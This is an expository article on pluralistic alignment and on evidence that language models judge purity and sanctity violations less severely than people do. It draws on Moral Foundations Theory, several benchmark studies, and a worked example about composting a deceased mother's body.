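# Pluralistic alignment as a remedy for language models' underweighting of purity and sanctity

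## Purity concerns and three kinds of pluralism

Pluralistic alignment is a family of proposals for building AI systems that reflect the variety of values people hold, rather than one averaged set. Most of the work concerns large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. A model's default profile is the pattern of weights its answers to moral questions give to different moral concerns when nobody has told it which values to reflect.

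Purity concerns, which some researchers call sanctity concerns, are judgments that an act degrades, defiles or desecrates, even if it harms nobody. Several studies find that language models judge purity violations less severely than people do, but judge harm and unfairness at least as severely. A model's default judgments may therefore serve some people badly. A developer could give purity more weight for everyone, but people differ a good deal over purity, so the new default would still suit only some of them. Pluralistic alignment would replace or supplement the single default, and its three versions would give the same person quite different answers.

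### Moral Foundations Theory

This vocabulary comes from Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral intuitions into a few kinds called foundations. According to *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023), Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed the first list in 2004 after reviewing evolutionary psychology, cultural psychology and anthropology. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, which describes the societies most psychology samples come from.) The theory holds that people everywhere have the same few intuitions available to them and that each culture builds its own morality on these. In this way it tries to explain both common ground and bitter disagreement.

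The original list had five foundations. Care and fairness are the individualizing foundations because they protect individuals from harm and unfair treatment. Loyalty, authority and purity are the binding foundations because they hold groups and institutions together. Some researchers add liberty, and *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* mentions honor and ownership as further candidates. The violations below come, with some trimming, from a set of test scenarios quoted in *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women*.

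| Foundation | What it concerns | Example violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Care | Emotional or physical damage to another | A woman remarks aloud on how fat another woman looks in her jeans |
| Fairness | Cheating and unequal treatment | A boy jumps the line because his friend works there |
| Loyalty | Standing by one's own group | An ambassador jokes abroad about how stupid his compatriots are |
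| Authority | Deference to legitimate authority and tradition | An employee tries to undermine her boss's ideas in front of others |
| Purity | Bodily and spiritual contamination and degradation | A morgue worker eats his pizza off a dead body |
| Liberty (sometimes added) | Domination and coercion | A man forbids his wife any clothing he has not approved |

In the United States, liberals score slightly higher than conservatives on care and fairness, and conservatives score higher on loyalty, authority and purity. Atari and colleagues say this pattern has been replicated several times. So raising or lowering a model's weight on purity is not politically neutral.

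### What purity covers

Besides disgust, purity concerns cover the body (which some people think of as a temple with something sacred inside), sex and chastity, dietary rules, treatment of the dead, and the sacred generally. People who score high on purity in the original questionnaire tend to attend religious services more often, value self-discipline, and feel disgust more easily.

Atari and colleagues cite an example from fieldwork in India. Brahmins there consider it wrong for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father dies, because this violates practices meant to deal with "death pollution". No one suffers from the haircut, and in most Western settings it would not even count as disrespect toward the father.

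On this theory, moral evaluations are fast, automatic intuitions, and purity intuitions respond to contamination or degradation rather than harm. Removing the harm from a case therefore removes the care objection but not the purity objection, so the judgment persists even when everyone agrees that nobody was hurt. For example, the newer questionnaire includes the statement that people should try to use natural medicines rather than "chemically identical human-made ones". Chemically identical medicines have the same effects, so anyone who agrees with the statement is presumably responding to something else. Psychologists still dispute whether purity is a moral domain of its own or a name for harms that outsiders fail to see.

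When a model responds to someone with a purity concern, it should recognize that "But it doesn't hurt anyone" is true and relevant in many such cases but doesn't answer the objection.

### The three instruments

Studies of models' moral profiles mostly borrow tests that psychologists wrote for people. Three of them matter here.

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) has 30 scored items, six for each foundation. On half of the items, respondents rate how relevant a consideration is when they decide whether something is right or wrong. On the other half, they rate how far they agree with a moral statement, such as "People should not do things that are disgusting, even if no one is harmed." Each answer is scored from 0 to 5, so the score for each foundation runs from 0 to 30. The self-scorable version, *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2008), lists average scores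 for politically moderate Americans of 20.2 for care, 20.5 for fairness, 16.0 for loyalty, 16.5 for authority and 12.6 for purity.

*Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of personality measures, notes that the MFQ's five-part structure did not hold in a study of 27 countries. If the items do not correlate with one another in the same way in two countries, a difference in scores between those countries is hard to interpret.

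Atari and colleagues wrote the revision, the MFQ-2, partly to fix this. They started from 116 new statements and cut them down over several rounds of testing to 36, and the project as a whole drew on 25 populations. They dropped the relevance questions. Respondents now say how well each statement describes them, from 1 to 5, and the score for a foundation is the average of its six statements. Fairness became two foundations, equality (equal treatment and equal outcomes) and proportionality (rewards in line with merit). The six purity statements concern:

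- the body as a temple
- chastity
- foul language
- unease about an acquaintance's harmless sexual fetish
- natural medicines
- virginity until marriage

Half of these are about sex, and none is about the dead. The scale is also unreliable in some places. *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation*, a re-analysis of answers from trainee teachers in Ghana, reports a reliability below 0.70, the usual minimum, for the purity scale. So a gap between a model's purity score and a Ghanaian one could be partly an artifact of the questionnaire.

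The Moral Foundations Vignettes are 132 one-sentence scenarios, each beginning "You see". Respondents rate how wrong the act is, from "not at all wrong" to "extremely wrong". The developers tried each scenario on roughly 30 people and kept it only if at least 60% chose the intended foundation as the main reason the act was wrong and fewer than 20% chose any single other one. Unlike both questionnaires, the vignettes include liberty. They also need adapting for use in other countries. For example, *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women* replaced the American ambassador who jokes in Britain with a Polish one in Germany.

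Purity's rank among the five foundations depends on the instrument. It comes last in the MFQ averages for American moderates, but in the developers' tests of the vignettes, purity violations drew the harshest ratings of any foundation, averaging 2.8 on a scale from 0 to 4, against 2.0 for loyalty. These results are compatible because the questionnaire mostly measures which principles people endorse, while the vignettes measure how they judge particular acts, and the vignette writers decide how shocking those acts are. Neither instrument alone can therefore establish that people care less about purity than about care. Comparing a model with people on the same items is more reliable.

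Neither kind of test comes very close to ordinary disputes about the dead. A few of the vignettes involve corpses. The morgue pizza scenario scored 3.2 out of 4, and 73% of raters classed it as a purity violation. A story about a remote tribe that eats its dead scored 2.3, and 24% of raters saw nothing wrong. But all the purity scenarios contain something physically disgusting, and the developers left out desecrated flags and crosses because such things may become sacred for reasons that belong to other foundations. What a family should do with a parent's body, when everyone involved means well, is a less extreme purity question, and the test results apply to it mainly by analogy.

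### A question about composting

For example, a woman whose mother has died might ask a language model whether it would be wrong to have the body composted, as her brother wants. She feels that this would degrade their mother.

The shares below come from an imaginary survey that asked a whole population her question and sorted the replies.

| View of composting the mother's body | Share (invented) |
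| --- | --- |
| It harms no one and is fine | 45% |
| The mother's wishes decide | 25% |
| It is good for the earth | 10% |
| It desecrates the body | 15% |
| Religious law forbids it | 5% |

The last two groups (20% in total) call it wrong, while the first and third (55%) approve. The remaining 25% could go either way, since they would presumably object if the mother had asked for a burial.

A model with a single default that weighs harm most heavily would tell the woman, roughly, that her feelings are natural but composting is not wrong because it harms nobody. It would say the same to her brother and to anyone else who asked. Nearly half the population would be satisfied with this answer, but it does not address the one concern she raised.

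### Three definitions of pluralism

In *Position*, a roadmap for the field, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) trace the single default partly to training. Common methods fit a model to human preferences as if there were one average preference, and treat disagreement between people as noise. The roadmap sets out three alternatives, using M for the model, x for a query and y for a response.

**Overton pluralism.** The name comes from the Overton window, a term in political science for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues separate correct answers, which someone can conclusively verify or which an overwhelming majority accepts, from reasonable ones, which have suggestive but inconclusive evidence or the agreement of "significant swaths" of the population. Developers may rule out some answers on other grounds, such as safety. If R is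 the set of reasonable pairings of query and answer, and Y the set of possible answers, the window for a query is

W(x) = {y ∈ Y | (x, y) ∈ R}

and a model is Overton-pluralistic if M(x) = W(x). It has to give every reasonable answer and no unreasonable one, though a single reply that synthesizes them all will do.

The woman would then hear five views: many people see nothing wrong with composting because it harms no one, others would go by what her mother wanted, some think it is good for the earth, some share her sense that it desecrates the body, and some believe religious law forbids it. Coverage is the share of the distinct views that a response represents, so a reply that mentioned only the first three would have a coverage of 60%.

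Whoever applies the definition still has to decide which answers belong in the window, which is the hard part. One method that Sorensen and colleagues suggest is to survey a population, cluster similar answers and keep those above some minimum level of support. In the invented population, a 10% minimum excludes the religious-law view, and an 18% minimum also excludes the desecration view. But a researcher who had clustered the two together as "it is wrong" would have found 20% support and kept them. For a minority concern like purity, a routine decision about clustering can determine whether the model mentions it at all.

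**Steerable pluralism.** The model gets a second input, an attribute a from a set A of values, perspectives or groups that developers want it to be able to reflect. It is steerably pluralistic with respect to A if, for every a in A, the response M(x, a) faithfully reflects a, meaning that it is consistent with a or follows from it. The response has to be one that holders of the perspective would actually give, not just a different one.

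Suppose the woman has told the model that she regards the body as sacred after death. The model would answer that composting her mother is wrong on this view, and explain why. Her brother, who has stated a different view, would get a different answer.

Somebody has to state the attribute, and somebody has to decide which attributes are acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues give hate speech as an example of one that developers may want to exclude. The choice of attribute also changes what counts as faithful. An ethical framework may allow only one faithful answer to a dilemma, but members of a religious community may well disagree about composting, and a model that gives a single answer for the whole community stereotypes them.

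**Distributional pluralism.** Let G be a reference population, the people whose judgments the model is supposed to match. A model is distributionally pluralistic with respect to G if, for a given query, it is as likely to give each response as G is. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, write this as

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

where P_M is the model's probability of giving answer y, P_H is the frequency of that answer among humans, and g is the declared reference group. P_H is an estimate from a sample of people, so the target itself is uncertain.

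If the woman asked a hundred separate times, about 45 replies would say that composting harms no one, 25 that the mother's wishes should decide, 10 that it is good for the earth, 15 that it desecrates the body and 5 that religious law forbids it. Because she asks only once, she has a one-in-five chance of hearing that composting is wrong, and the reply she gets doesn't depend on anything about her.

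That is probably a poor way to advise a grieving person. Sorensen and colleagues mostly have in mind uses where the model stands in for a population, as when researchers pilot a survey, and they note that the randomness is unwelcome where a model's behavior needs tight control. The definition does make the default's shortfall easy to measure. A standard measure is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares and runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. A default that always answered "it harms no one" would be 0.55 from the invented population.

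Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical case in which a model reproduces a population's overall distribution of views exactly but reverses the views of the two groups inside it. Suppose that half of the invented population is religious and half secular, and that 36% of the religious half and 4% of the secular half call composting wrong, for a total of 20%. A model that swapped the two figures would still score perfectly on the total but would misrepresent both groups on the question that divides them. Anyone who claims that a model is pluralistic therefore needs to name the reference population, and for purity, a national average may be the wrong one to use.

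Research covers the three kinds of pluralism unevenly. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 works that specify both a pluralistic objective and an empirically grounded group of people to measure it against. Some works fall under more than one heading, giving 18 entries for distributional pluralism, 16 for steerable and 4 for Overton. All 4 Overton entries used an aggregate population as the reference, and none tested whether a model's range of reasonable views covers those of a particular country or subgroup, such as a religious community.

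## How far default profiles depart from human judgments on purity

Models tend to rate purity violations as less wrong than Americans do, but the evidence is thinner than the usual summary suggests. Their ratings fall further below people's on loyalty than on purity, the purity gap varies a lot from model to model, and the main study to compare models with people shows that gap only in a chart.

### Measuring the gap

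Most of the evidence comes from the Moral Foundations Vignettes. A researcher takes one vignette, such as the morgue pizza scenario, and asks a model to rate how wrong the act is from 0 to 4. A model's answers are partly random, so the researcher asks many times and averages the ratings. If a model answered 3 in seven tries out of ten and 2 in the other three, its score would be 2.7. American raters gave this scenario 3.2, so the gap would be −0.5. The model's purity gap is the average of these gaps over all the purity vignettes, and a negative number means the model is more lenient than people.

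Some providers disclose the probability that a model assigns to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers can then calculate the model's average rating from a single query by multiplying each possible rating by its probability and adding up the results. But this method excludes many systems. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) relies on it and therefore had to leave out Anthropic's Claude, which doesn't provide the probabilities. The paper also tested its five models with reasoning switched off, because researchers cannot extract the probabilities after a model has deliberated. For models that reason before they answer, researchers can use repeated queries instead.

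### Twenty-one models and an American baseline

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave 116 vignettes to 21 models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each vignette went in as a separate query, so earlier answers could not influence later ones. For the xAI models and OpenAI's non-reasoning models, Kirgis computed an expected rating from the three likeliest answers:

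E = s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ + s₃p₃

where s is a rating and p its probability. For all the others, Kirgis averaged ten answers. (As printed, the formula does not rescale the three probabilities to sum to 1, so it slightly understates the rating whenever a fourth answer has some probability. The effect is probably small.) The gap for foundation f and provider p is then

Δ(f, p) = average over vignettes q of [s(q, p) − h(q)]

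where s(q, p) is the models' rating of a vignette and h(q) is the average human rating of it.

The models ranked the foundations in roughly the same order as people did. On average, they rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more wrong than the American respondents did, and violations of loyalty, authority and purity as less wrong. The largest gap was on loyalty, not purity, and OpenAI's models gave loyalty violations particularly low ratings. Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train for directly. One of the loyalty scenarios has an employee joking with competitors about his company's bad year. Raising only the weight on purity would therefore leave the largest gap in place.

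Kirgis also included breaches of mere convention, such as refusing to replace an old rotary phone. All the models except Meta's and xAI's scored these at about zero, judging them more leniently than people did. Part of the purity gap may therefore reflect a general tendency not to condemn odd but harmless behavior.

For almost every provider, the larger and more capable models were further from the human baseline. Kirgis describes the movement as lower ratings for foundations like loyalty and authority and higher ratings for care, fairness and liberty, but doesn't name purity, so the finding is weaker evidence about purity than about those foundations. By contrast, an earlier study by Abdulhai and colleagues found that larger models matched human moral and political values more closely, according to the summary in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues,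 2026). Both findings could be right if size first helped models understand the questions and later training then moved their answers away from the human baseline, but that is a guess.

Default profiles also differ by provider. Kirgis used principal component analysis, which finds the dimensions along which a set of profiles varies most. The first dimension mainly reflected loyalty. The second was a trade-off of purity against fairness and liberty. Models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI were closer to the human baseline than recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

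### Recasting purity as harm

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MM-MoralBench*, tested models that take both images and text. They had GPT-4o rewrite each of the 116 vignettes in ten versions, with new characters and places, and turned the resulting 1,160 scenarios into pictures with speech bubbles. The models had three tasks:

- say whether the act was wrong
- name the foundation it violated, or answer "not morally wrong"
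- choose between an acceptable line of dialogue and a violating one

Of the 27 models in the current version of the paper, purity was the foundation on which 16 performed worst, including all four closed models. GPT-5, the best performer overall, averaged 91% accuracy on fairness, 83% on care and 64% on purity, where random guessing would give 38%.

Yan and colleagues contrast this with people, who rate purity violations the most wrong of all. In the original American ratings, purity ranks highest only narrowly, with an average of 2.81, against 2.80 for fairness and 2.79 for care. However, only 88.8% of respondents called the purity violations wrong, compared with 96.5% for fairness. If everyone else answered 0, the people who objected gave purity violations about 3.2 on average and fairness violations about 2.9. Fewer people object to purity violations, but those who do judge them more harshly,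 a difference that the overall averages don't show.

The models also misclassified violations of the binding foundations, often as acceptable or outside morality, and often as violations of care or fairness. For the woman asking about her mother's body, mistaking purity for care or fairness may matter more than a low rating. A model that treats "this degrades her" as a claim about harm will find no victim and answer that composting is fine. Giving purity more weight would not help her if the model never recognized her objection as one about purity.

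These accuracy scores are good evidence that models handle purity less reliably than care, but they do not measure how much less severely models judge purity violations. Some of the errors come from misreading the pictures, and even people do not always agree on which foundation a vignette violates.

### Six chat platforms

*Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, by Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (January 2026), reports six chatbots' ratings of 90 vignettes. The researchers entered the vignettes by hand on the public chat sites, five times each and in a different order each time. They collected no human ratings, but the American averages that Yan and colleagues reproduce allow a rough comparison. The comparison is rough because those averages cover all 116 moral vignettes.

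| Average wrongness, 0 to 4 | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Purity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American respondents | 2.79 | 2.80 | 1.99 | 2.81 |
| Claude | – | 2.93 | 1.19 | – |
| DeepSeek V-3 | 3.13 | 3.15 | – | 2.92 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.31 | – | 1.42 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4 | 2.52 | 2.98 | 1.30 | – |
| Grok 3 | – | – | – | 2.58 |
| Mistral | – | 2.75 | – | 2.74 |

(A dash marks an average that the paper leaves to its supplement.)

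On these figures, Gemini and Grok are clearly more lenient than Americans about purity, Mistral is about the same, and DeepSeek is slightly harsher. DeepSeek still underweights purity relative to care and fairness, because it rates violations of those two as worse, while Americans rate all three about equally. Gemini is 0.45 below people on purity and 0.48 below on care, so its leniency has little to do with purity in particular. Neither Gemini nor GPT-4 fits the common claim that models judge harm at least as severely as people do. The shortfalls on loyalty, from 0.57 to 0.80, are larger than any on purity.

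Random variation probably doesn't explain the differences between chatbots on purity. Oliver and colleagues measured how consistently each chatbot rated the same vignettes across the five rounds, using Cronbach's alpha, where 1 means perfect consistency. Average consistency was higher for purity than for any other foundation, at 0.97.

Each chatbot also had to justify every rating in one sentence, which could have shown whether it recast purity as harm. But the paper gives two incompatible figures, 93.0% and 32.3%, for the share of purity justifications that its classifier traced back to purity, and its explanation doesn't reconcile them.

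### Models released in 2026

The models in Kirgis's study and the six-platform study date from 2025 or earlier. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, most of them newer, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They asked the models which of two people, each described by one act, was morally better, and repeated this with different pairs drawn from 229 acts. They scored the acts with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the winner of each contest takes points from the loser. Every act started at 1000.

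Purity acts received the lowest ratings in all ten models, averaging 972, against 994 for care and 1019 for authority. The models were asked who is better, so a low rating means they tended to judge the people in the purity acts more harshly. This may be because the models give purity serious weight, or because the purity acts in the set were worse than the others. Zhang and colleagues did not collect human Elo ratings for each foundation, so their results can't separate these explanations. If anything, the results are slight evidence against the idea that current models disregard purity violations.

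Other recent results are mixed. GPT-5 scored 64% on purity in MM-MoralBench, against 59% for GPT-4o, and *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) found that two Qwen3 models scored above the Norwegian average on purity. The claim that models underweight purity is therefore best supported when models from 2025 or earlier are compared with Americans.

### Missing concept or low weight

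A model might judge purity violations leniently because it can't distinguish purity from other concerns, or because it can but gives purity little weight. The difference matters for pluralistic alignment because nobody can steer a model toward a perspective it can't represent.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, used linear probing to look for the concept of purity inside three small open models from the research institute Ai2. As a model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that uses only these numbers to predict whether the sentence expresses, say, a purity violation or is a neutral sentence on the same topic. If such a simple classifier succeeds, the activations must contain that information in an accessible form.

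Reblitz-Richardson trained one probe per foundation at each layer on 32 pairs of sentences and tested it on eight more. In the smallest model, the probes for all six foundations, including purity, reached 100% accuracy at their best layer. Because the test sets were tiny, these scores are evidence that the foundations are easy to detect, but not that the probes are always right. Purity was no harder to detect than care, and the direction its probe found in the activations was the most stable of the six when Reblitz-Richardson resampled the training sentences.

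Yu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with larger models. They took seven base models (trained to predict text, with no further tuning) and used vignettes to derive a direction in the activations for each foundation. They then tested whether these directions identified Reddit posts that people had labeled with the same foundation. All five foundations were separable in all seven models, and the strongest of the 35 results was for purity, in Qwen2.5-7B. When the researchers pushed a model's activations along one of these directions, its questionnaire answers shifted accordingly, so the concept affects the model's output.

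These results make it unlikely that models lack the concept of purity, at least in open models. They don't measure how much weight models give it, because a probe could detect the concept perfectly in a model that treated desecration as trivial. Low weight is the better explanation for the lenient ratings, mostly by elimination.

Recasting is harder to explain, since a model may detect purity internally and still discuss the case in terms of harm. Reblitz-Richardson found that the care and purity directions fell into the same cluster at 10 of 16 layers in the smallest model, although Moral Foundations Theory puts the two in different groups, and suggests that both concern protecting something vulnerable. This clustering is weak evidence about the source of the recasting. At the one layer for which the main text gives full figures, the similarity between care and purity is 0.23, on a scale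 where 1 means identical directions and 0 unrelated ones, compared with an average of 0.26 for all pairs of foundations.

### Doubts about the measurements

Psychologists add up a person's answers to different purity items because those answers tend to correlate in people, but the same can't be assumed of models. Kirgis's data are partly reassuring, since models that rated loyalty violations harshly also tended to rate authority and purity violations harshly, as the theory predicts. But care ratings did not correlate strongly with fairness ratings, though they did correlate with purity and authority ratings. Kirgis suspects this is because every provider trains its models to avoid toxic output. If so, a model's purity score may partly measure its caution about unpleasant material, which many of the purity vignettes contain.

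The instruments also give inconsistent results. Oliver and colleagues cite Nunes and colleagues, who found that models' scores on the questionnaire and the vignettes do not correlate, and Ji and colleagues, who found that neither score predicts which of two moral statements a model will favor. Without a correlation between the two tests, we can infer little from a model's purity score on one about its score on the other, and probably less about the advice it would give a grieving family. A weak correlation would have been unsurprising, since the tests measure somewhat different things in people too.

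Results also depend on how the questions are presented and in what language. When the researchers in the Norwegian study presented the questions in a batch, no model gave answers good enough to analyze, and the three Qwen models gave none that the researchers could parse, whichever way the answer scale ran. GPT-4o's overall score on MM-MoralBench fell from 73% in English to 56% in Chinese, and GPT-5's fell from 77% to 71%.

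Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, report more stability. They asked eight current models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases, then added irrelevant stories, details or chat histories. The additions often changed how many features a model listed but hardly changed their content. This is encouraging about whether models notice purity, but they did not ask for severity ratings, so a model's judgments of how much each feature matters could still be unstable.

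The table above, Kirgis, and Yan and colleagues all use the same American ratings, which Clifford and colleagues published with the vignettes in 2015, so they are not three independent confirmations. Each scenario had about 30 raters. If their ratings have a standard deviation of one point, the average for a single scenario has a standard error of about 0.18, and the average for a whole foundation has a smaller one. A bigger problem is that the American average combines liberals and conservatives, who differ on purity. A model that rates purity violations as less severe than the average might match American liberals almost exactly and be less severe only than conservatives.

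*Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) draws on a wider baseline, MFQ-2 averages from 22 countries, but uses it to check models' estimates of different nations' values rather than the models' own profiles. New human ratings collected online may include answers that respondents had a chatbot write, a problem that the 2015 ratings predate. Kilov and colleagues cite evidence that contamination of 3% to 7% can be enough to distort results.

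### Training text or later tuning

A model's default profile could come from the text it learned from or from the later tuning that turns it into an assistant. Kirgis found that models cluster by provider and considers this consistent with tuning as the cause, but did not test it. Yan and colleagues point to developers' emphasis on preventing harm and bias, and add that purity involves religion and sex, which are sensitive subjects. But they also found that models from the same family make similar moral decisions, which they attribute to the initial training. Clustering by company or family can't show which explanation is right, because the same company chooses both the text and the tuning.

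Yu and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of the same models. Tuning made purity easier to separate from ordinary social norms in Mistral-7B and care easier to separate in Llama-3.1-8B, but it made all five foundations harder to separate in Qwen2.5-7B. So there is no sign that tuning consistently suppresses purity. But these results concern how distinctly a model represents purity, not how wrong it rates purity violations.

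A more direct test would have the base and tuned versions of one model rate the same purity vignettes, then compare both sets of ratings with people's. If the base version were already too lenient, the likely cause would be the training text, and if only the tuned version were too lenient, the likely cause would be the tuning. None of these studies reports that comparison, so developers who want to close the purity gap do not yet know which stage of training to change.

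## Answers that set out the range of reasonable views

An Overton-pluralistic model should give the woman asking about composting a reply that includes her view, even if it has no information about her. Whether it does depends on who collects the candidate views, which ones they rule out, how the model combines the rest, and how someone checks the result. A purity view can be lost at any of these steps. On the best available test, models' replies represented about 40% of the views people held, and the test contains no question about purity.

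### Which views count as reasonable

Developers can collect views by surveying people and clustering their answers. Sorensen and colleagues also suggest listing unreasonable answers to each question and using an entailment model (a classifier that predicts whether one text implies another) to check whether a reply contains any of them. This would catch unreasonable answers, but it couldn't show which reasonable ones a reply left out.

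Their definition counts a view as reasonable if it has either suggestive evidence or broad agreement behind it, which matters a great deal for purity. Suppose a developer used only the evidence test and took "evidence" to mean empirical evidence. Researchers could study whether composting a body spreads disease and is better for the environment than burial. They could also look up what a religious law says, though that wouldn't show that anyone ought to obey it. But no measurement could show that composting desecrates a body, or that a dead woman's wishes should decide the matter. The developer would probably drop both views, which 40% of the invented population hold.

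It would be a mistake to exclude the view that composting a human body desecrates it on the grounds that its premise can't be tested. Evidence that composting harms no one supports only the factual half of the opposing view. The other half, that a harmless act is therefore fine, is a moral claim, and measurement supports it no better than the claim that a body is sacred. Applied consistently, the empirical test would rule out every moral verdict on the list. The realistic danger is that developers will apply it inconsistently, excluding the desecration view but accepting the harm-based one because its factual premise can be checked.

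The popular-support test avoids this problem, and purity views will mostly have to qualify as reasonable through it. Whether they do depends on which population is chosen and how large a share of it must agree, and the definition doesn't specify that share. If experts decide instead, the result depends heavily on who the experts are.

Developers may also exclude views for safety reasons. They would have little reason to exclude the belief that composting degrades the dead. But some purity views about sex condemn whole groups of people, and a developer might reasonably leave those out even if many people hold them. A developer fully committed to Overton pluralism might therefore still omit some common purity views.

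### Composing the reply

A developer can instruct a model to present several views, or sample several replies and have a model merge them. Ordinary tuning already does some of this. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, put 434 short controversial questions to versions of Llama 2, five times each, and had GPT-4 classify the replies as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". The base model mostly took one side. The chat version presented both sides much more often, and its five replies to a question were more alike, so tuning had moved some of the variety between replies into each reply.

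Lake and colleagues also found that the tuned model omitted little useful information that the base model had offered. But they used GPT-4 to rate usefulness, so if it rated a purity argument as unhelpful, omitting that argument would not have counted as a loss. A reply can also count as "both" without giving anyone's actual reasons. For example, "Composting is safe, though some families find it upsetting" might well qualify.

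An answer can also mention a view without giving it much weight. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) examined the explanations models wrote before recommending a course of action in clinical cases. The models usually discussed values on both sides, with an average coverage score of 0.86. The score for balanced emphasis was only 0.61, which suggests they may have spent more words on the values that supported their choice. Their recommendations, meanwhile, were highly consistent.

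The woman could easily get a reply that includes all five views but gives the desecration view one sentence and the harm view three paragraphs, then concludes that composting is fine. The default profile would still have determined that conclusion. The formal definition of Overton pluralism allows this, because it specifies which answers a reply contains but not how much space each one gets or whether the model may endorse one at the end.

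Models may also decline to voice some views. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, mapped the range of political positions that each of 27 models would argue for, which they call the model's Overton window. The models wrote short essays on the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire with one economic axis and one running from authoritarian to libertarian. Each model did this once without a role and once in each of eight extreme personas, and GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the essays. The windows covered from 0.3% of the possible area for Claude 2.1 to 67.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Newer models often had wider windows than older ones, but models rarely argued for extreme authoritarian positions, even when told to.

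This is only indirect evidence about purity, since the test doesn't score purity and an authoritarian position is not the same thing as a purity concern. Arguing for a view also differs from reporting that people hold it. DeepSeek R1 had a window of just 1.3%, yet a model of the same name had the second-highest coverage in the benchmark described below. (Azzopardi and Moshfeghi ran the open models on their own hardware, so theirs may have been a smaller version.)

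### Coverage and validity

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned the definition into a score. For a model M, a question x and a window of reasonable views W(x),

Coverage(M, x) = (1 / |W(x)|) × Σ 1{y ∈ M(x)}

where the sum runs over the views y in W(x), and 1{y ∈ M(x)} is 1 if the reply represents y and 0 if it doesn't. A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all the questions.

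This formula counts a view held by 2% of people as much as one held by 60%. The prevalence-weighted variant replaces the equal weights with each view's share of the population, w(y):

Weighted coverage(M, x) = Σ w(y) × 1{y ∈ M(x)}

In their data, for example, a question about gun control produced six views. A reply that represented only the call for stricter laws (61% of participants) and a mixed position (5%) would have a coverage of 2/6, or 0.33, but a weighted coverage of about 0.66.

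A model could raise either score by listing every view it can think of. Wu and Bodhwani therefore argue that coverage needs a companion measure, validity:

Validity = (views in the reply that people support) / (all views in the reply)

They also recommend removing duplicates first, so that a model can't present one position in three wordings and get credit for three views. Here is how some possible replies to the composting question would score:

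| Reply | Coverage | Weighted coverage | Validity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only "it harms no one" | 0.20 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| The first three views (no harm, her wishes, good for the earth) | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Only the two purity views | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| All five views | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All five, plus five that nobody holds | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The reply with the first three views leaves out everyone who thinks composting is wrong, yet it has perfect validity and a weighted coverage of 0.80, well above the 0.48 that real models averaged. Neither score shows which views are missing, and weighting reduces the penalty for ignoring a minority. A developer who cares about purity should report the coverage of purity views separately.

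The weighted score also depends heavily on the reference population. If 36% of the religious half of the population and 4% of the secular half call composting wrong, the reply that scores 0.80 overall scores 0.96 among secular people and 0.64 among religious people.

### OvertonBench

Poole-Dayan and colleagues built a benchmark, OvertonBench, around these scores. They recruited 1,208 people in the United States, chosen to match the population on age, gender, ethnicity and political party. There were 60 questions, 15 of them political and 45 about everyday values, and each participant answered three, which makes about 60 people per question. For each question, participants

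- wrote a short answer of their own
- rated replies from eight models on how well each represented their perspective, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("fully")
- voted on at least ten other participants' answers (agree, disagree or neutral)

A clustering algorithm grouped people who voted similarly on statements, and each group counted as one view. The groups seem to reflect real differences of opinion, since members approved of one another's statements 85% of the time and of outsiders' statements 49% of the time. A reply counted as covering a view if that group gave it an average rating of at least 4 ("mostly represented").

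This method lets the people who hold a view decide whether a reply has represented it. That is an important advantage over earlier tests such as Modular Pluralism and VITAL, which checked replies against a ready-made list of values or asked which of two replies seemed more pluralistic.

The scores were low. (They are adjusted for how hard each question was.)

| Model | Coverage | Weighted coverage | Coverage, political questions | Coverage, everyday questions |
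| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| o4-mini | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

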